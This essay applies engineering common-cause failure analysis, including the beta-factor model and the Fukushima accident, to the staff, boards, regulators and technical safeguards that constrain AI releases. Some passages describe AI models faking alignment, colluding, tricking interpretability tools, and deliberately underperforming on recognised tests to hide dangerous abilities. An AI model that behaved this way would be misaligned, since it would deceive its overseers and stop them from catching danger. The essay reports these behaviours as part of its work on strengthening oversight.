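Suppose five constraints each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop a dangerous release. This figure and the other inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. If the constraints are independent, so that the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

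Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a common cause, a single condition that disables all five. Each constraint still fails 20 per cent of the time overall, so it must fail about 11 per cent of the time when the common cause is absent. The chance that all five fail is now:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵ ≈ 0.1

The chance that all five constraints fail is now about 300 times higher than before. Together they protect only as well as about 1.4 independent constraints (ln 0.1 / ln 0.2 ≈ 1.4). Checking them one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each has the same failure rate in both cases.

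### How engineers handle shared failures

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the nuclear industry has led the work on it since the 1970s. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to the same problem. For example, a technician who misreads a manual might set two pressure sensors wrongly. The misreading is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the same person set both sensors.

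The most widely used model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the example above, β is 0.5 because the common cause accounts for half of each constraint's 20 per cent. The table gives the results for the five constraints at other values of β.

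| β | Chance of the common cause | Chance that all five fail | Independent constraints that would protect as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.03% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.23% | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 6.0% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10.0% | 1.4 |

Engineers usually assume a β well below 0.5. An international standard for safety equipment gives 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors, and a 1987 checklist gives up to 0.3 for the worst designs. But those figures are for hardware components, which engineers can deliberately keep apart. The people who constrain an AI developer often read the same test results and worry about the same rivals, so a higher value seems plausible, though nobody has the failure data to estimate one.

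The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component. According to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nuclear risk studies now mostly use other models, which can allow for a cause that disables only some components. If the common cause disabled only four of the five constraints, and the fifth still failed 20 per cent of the time, the chance that all five fail would drop from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

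### What happened at Fukushima

In the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. The first large tsunami waves arrived about 46 minutes later.

The tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 was over 14 metres high, but the plant's defences could withstand waves of only up to 5.7 metres, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011). The water knocked out every power source except one diesel generator. Three reactors lost their cooling and their fuel melted.

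The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had provided three levels of protection: reliable equipment for normal operation, equipment to correct a fault, and safety systems to control an accident. The IAEA's later report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, found that the flood caused common-cause failures at all three levels. Staff then had too little power and too few working instruments to limit the damage. Extra generators protect a plant if one breaks down, but not if water reaches them all. The surviving generator was cooled by air instead of seawater, and neither it nor its switchgear flooded.

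The people responsible for safety also failed together. The IAEA found that plant operators had assumed such an accident was unthinkable, and that neither regulators nor the government had challenged them. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had made a trial calculation that predicted a flood similar to the real one, but in 2011 it was still studying the question and had taken no interim precautions.

### How separate organisations make the same mistake

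Two organisations can fail together even if neither influences the other, because some problems are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

The same reasoning can be applied to a developer that tests its own system and an outside evaluator that checks it. If b is the developer's chance of missing a danger and t is the evaluator's chance of missing it, both varying from system to system, then:

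chance that both miss it = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the systems that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Suppose half of all systems are easy to judge and half are hard. Suppose also that the developer and the evaluator each miss a danger in 2 per cent of the easy systems and 38 per cent of the hard ones, or 20 per cent overall. Multiplying the two averages gives a 4 per cent chance that both miss the danger, but the true figure is 7.2 per cent.

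Under a common engineering standard, whoever checks a system should be technically, managerially and financially independent of whoever built it. Ghanem argues that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still have the same blind spots if they rely on the same AI model or similar training data. Ghanem's article is about software security and its main claim is still a hypothesis, but it gives a reason for caution when a developer uses one of its own models to check another.

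### Shared failures in technical safeguards

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same analysis to technical safeguards. If ten safeguards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, but 10 per cent if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven failure modes might defeat each. The failure modes included a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends to share its makers' goals, AI systems that collude with one another, and a model that behaves well in training but dangerously elsewhere.

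One paper concluded that three techniques share almost all of their failure modes. The techniques are having people rate a model's answers, having another AI rate them, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are cheap and fit easily into developers' existing training methods.

Other techniques fail under different conditions. "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, would avoid many of the failure modes. But it would probably be less capable, so a company racing its competitors has little reason to build it.

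AI debate and representation engineering also complement each other. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge. This might expose a model that is only pretending to be safe, but it could fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering reads and alters a model's internal states, so it does not depend on debaters, but a deceptive model might trick it. Dung and Mai think the two together could cover almost all the failure modes, if developers can make them work together.

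Dung and Mai judged a sample of techniques on theoretical grounds and did not measure how often the techniques fail. They also left out governance, so they did not assess how often staff, boards and regulators fail together.

That advice still applies to institutions. A safeguard that fails for different reasons from the others can be worth more than a better one that shares their weaknesses. In the opening example, if the same cause also disabled a sixth constraint, the risk would stay at about 10 per cent, however reliable that constraint was otherwise. A sixth that failed half the time for unrelated reasons would cut the risk to about 5 per cent.

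### Five causes that could disable the constraints together

One reason the constraints are not fully independent is that they rely on the developer's own information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers have reasons to withhold important information, and that tests before release do not reliably predict the real risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) says there is also evidence that models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise. If a model hid a dangerous ability this way, the safety committee, the directors and the regulator could all receive the same reassuring result and make the same mistake, even if each studied it carefully.

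Rivalry can also weaken all the constraints, because staff and directors may fear losing to another company, while ministers and voters may fear losing to China. Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described governance failures as a direct cause of racing and unsafe deployment. If they are right, the failure of one constraint could intensify the race and so weaken the others.

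Secrecy hides the danger from people who might object. Ordinary commercial confidentiality already does this to some extent, and a classified programme can hide the danger from staff, judges and the public at once.

Most constraints need time to work, so a fast release can get ahead of them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after it put the model in its highest risk category for cyber capabilities. A chief executive can cancel a release within two days, but trustees would struggle to replace a board that quickly, and a legislature could not realistically pass a law. If AI makes research faster, the time between discovering a danger and releasing the system could shrink further, while courts and parliaments may take as long as they do now.

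The last cause is a sincere but mistaken belief, shared by everyone involved, that the system is safe. Then nobody refuses to work, leaks a document or orders a delay, even if they are all brave and conscientious. When the danger is kept secret, a few people still know about it and might talk, but here nobody knows.

### What each constraint needs

The table shows, for each constraint, when people can act on it, what they need to know, whether they have a veto, and which causes could disable it.

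| Constraint | When it acts | What people must know | Is there a veto? | What can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | during development and before release | the test results and the plans for release | only if the company cannot replace them in time | limited information, rivalry, secrecy, agreement |
| Suppliers | before training, or while they host the system | what the customer is running | briefly, over a hosted service | all five causes |
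| Board | before release | the test results, in time to act | yes | limited information, rivalry, speed, agreement |
| Shareholders | mostly after release | the risks that the company discloses | not for outside shareholders at Anthropic or Meta | all five causes |
| Regulators and ministers | before release in China, elsewhere mostly after it | the specific danger | sometimes, mainly over hosted models | all five causes |
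| Courts | mostly after harm | who caused the harm, and how | rarely | all five causes |
| Public opinion | days to years after people learn of the danger | that the danger exists | no | all five causes |

Agreement that the system is safe could disable every constraint in the table, even the threat of a lawsuit.

Multiplying all five failure rates also assumes that any constraint that works can stop the release by itself, but the table shows that most of them give nobody a veto. Suppose only the board and the government can stop a particular release, and each fails 20 per cent of the time. Even if their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 4 per cent, which is 125 times the original 0.00032. Staff, shareholders and the public can still help, but mainly by persuading the board or the government to act.

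### Errors in both directions

Constraints can also reinforce each other. Rausand and Lundteigen call this negative dependence, meaning that the failure of one part makes another less likely to fail. For example, if a board ignores a warning, an employee may leak it and prompt an official inquiry. Suppose the board fails 20 per cent of the time, and the government fails 20 per cent of the time without a leak but 10 per cent after one. If every board failure led to a leak, both would fail 2 per cent of the time instead of 4 per cent.

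Constraints reinforced each other in a similar way at OpenAI in 2026, when the press reported warnings that executives had apparently ignored and members of Congress then challenged the company. But this happened after the Hugging Face attack. Reinforcement also requires somebody who sees the danger and can speak about it, so it helps little when the work is secret and hardly at all when the people involved sincerely agree with it.

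Other errors come from multiplying guesses. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance at each, which implied about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won the nomination. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky cites this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

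*The multiple stage fallacy* describes the main mistake as estimating each stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed. Similarly, an estimate of how likely a regulator is to miss a danger should assume that the staff and directors have already let the system through, so its danger may be unusually hard to see.

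Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who are reluctant to give any stage a high probability can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. Small errors compound when many guesses are multiplied. If five independent constraints each fail 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, the chance that all of them fail is nearly eight times as high. With ten constraints, it is 58 times as high.

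*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite error, in which a long list of ways for something to happen makes it look too likely. The list of five common causes could mislead in this way. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of disabling all the constraints, the chance that at least one did so would be 9.6 per cent. But the causes tend to occur together, since a government that fears a rival may also hurry its programme and keep it secret. If they always occurred together, the chance would be only 2 per cent.

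Neither 0.00032 nor 0.1 is an estimate of the real risk. But if the constraints have a common cause of failure, even an unlikely one, its probability matters more than the exact number of constraints.

### Making the constraints more independent

Engineers reduce common-cause failures by keeping parts separate and making them different from each other. The closest equivalent for information is an outside evaluator with its own access to the system. Mehta proposes weighting hours of outside testing by how independent the testers are and how much they can see. Full access to a model's internals would have a weight of 1, and an ordinary customer's access would have a weight of 0.2. With these placeholder weights, 100 hours of testing by fully independent testers with ordinary access would count as 20 hours.

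Evaluators also need their own test methods, and they need to be chosen and paid by someone other than the developer. A government agency could assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers. It could also let them publish their findings without the developer's approval, after checking for details that would help an attacker.

Governments could measure part of this independence by adapting a ratio that Ghanem proposes for software. An agency might give the developer and the evaluator the same 100 test models with known dangers. If each missed 20 and their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss the same 4. If they shared 12 misses instead, three times as many, adding similar evaluators would help less than independence would imply.

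Protected reporting channels make it harder for management to control what others know. Existing American laws mostly protect employees who report to officials, so legislators could also protect employees who report to approved research groups with the expertise to judge the evidence. The channels should also cover internal use of AI systems and classified work, with security-cleared staff to receive the reports.

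Someone must then act on the report. Mehta proposes a government clearing house that would pass reports to expert groups independent of the developer. The groups would agree on their responses before an emergency. The scheme would start as a voluntary trial, because neither of the two American agencies Mehta suggests for the role has the power to require or enforce reports.

Separate legal authority matters because a report is of little use to an official who cannot stop the system. After Fukushima, the IAEA concluded that a nuclear regulator must be independent and have legal authority and technical competence. Several bodies had shared responsibility in Japan, and it was not always clear which could give binding orders. Dividing power among several AI regulators could create the same confusion unless each clearly has the power to act alone. At least one should also be independent of the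 officials who want to use the system.

A fixed waiting period before release would give slower constraints time to work. Mehta also suggests tightening controls when capabilities improve faster, much as some banking rules require larger reserves during a credit boom. Tighter controls would help most when a race is speeding up, which is also when developers would most want to avoid them.

These measures have drawbacks. Every additional veto could block a useful system, and every evaluator with access to the weights could leak them. Secure rooms and limits on copying could reduce the risk of leaks but would slow testing.

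Honest agreement that a model is harmless is the hardest common cause of failure to deal with, because an outside evaluator may share that belief. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. Developers could also decide before testing which results would stop a release, so that they cannot explain away a bad one. The most useful safeguards may be those that work whatever people believe. For example, a limit on how fast data can leave a server makes the weights harder to steal even if all the staff are sure the model is harmless.
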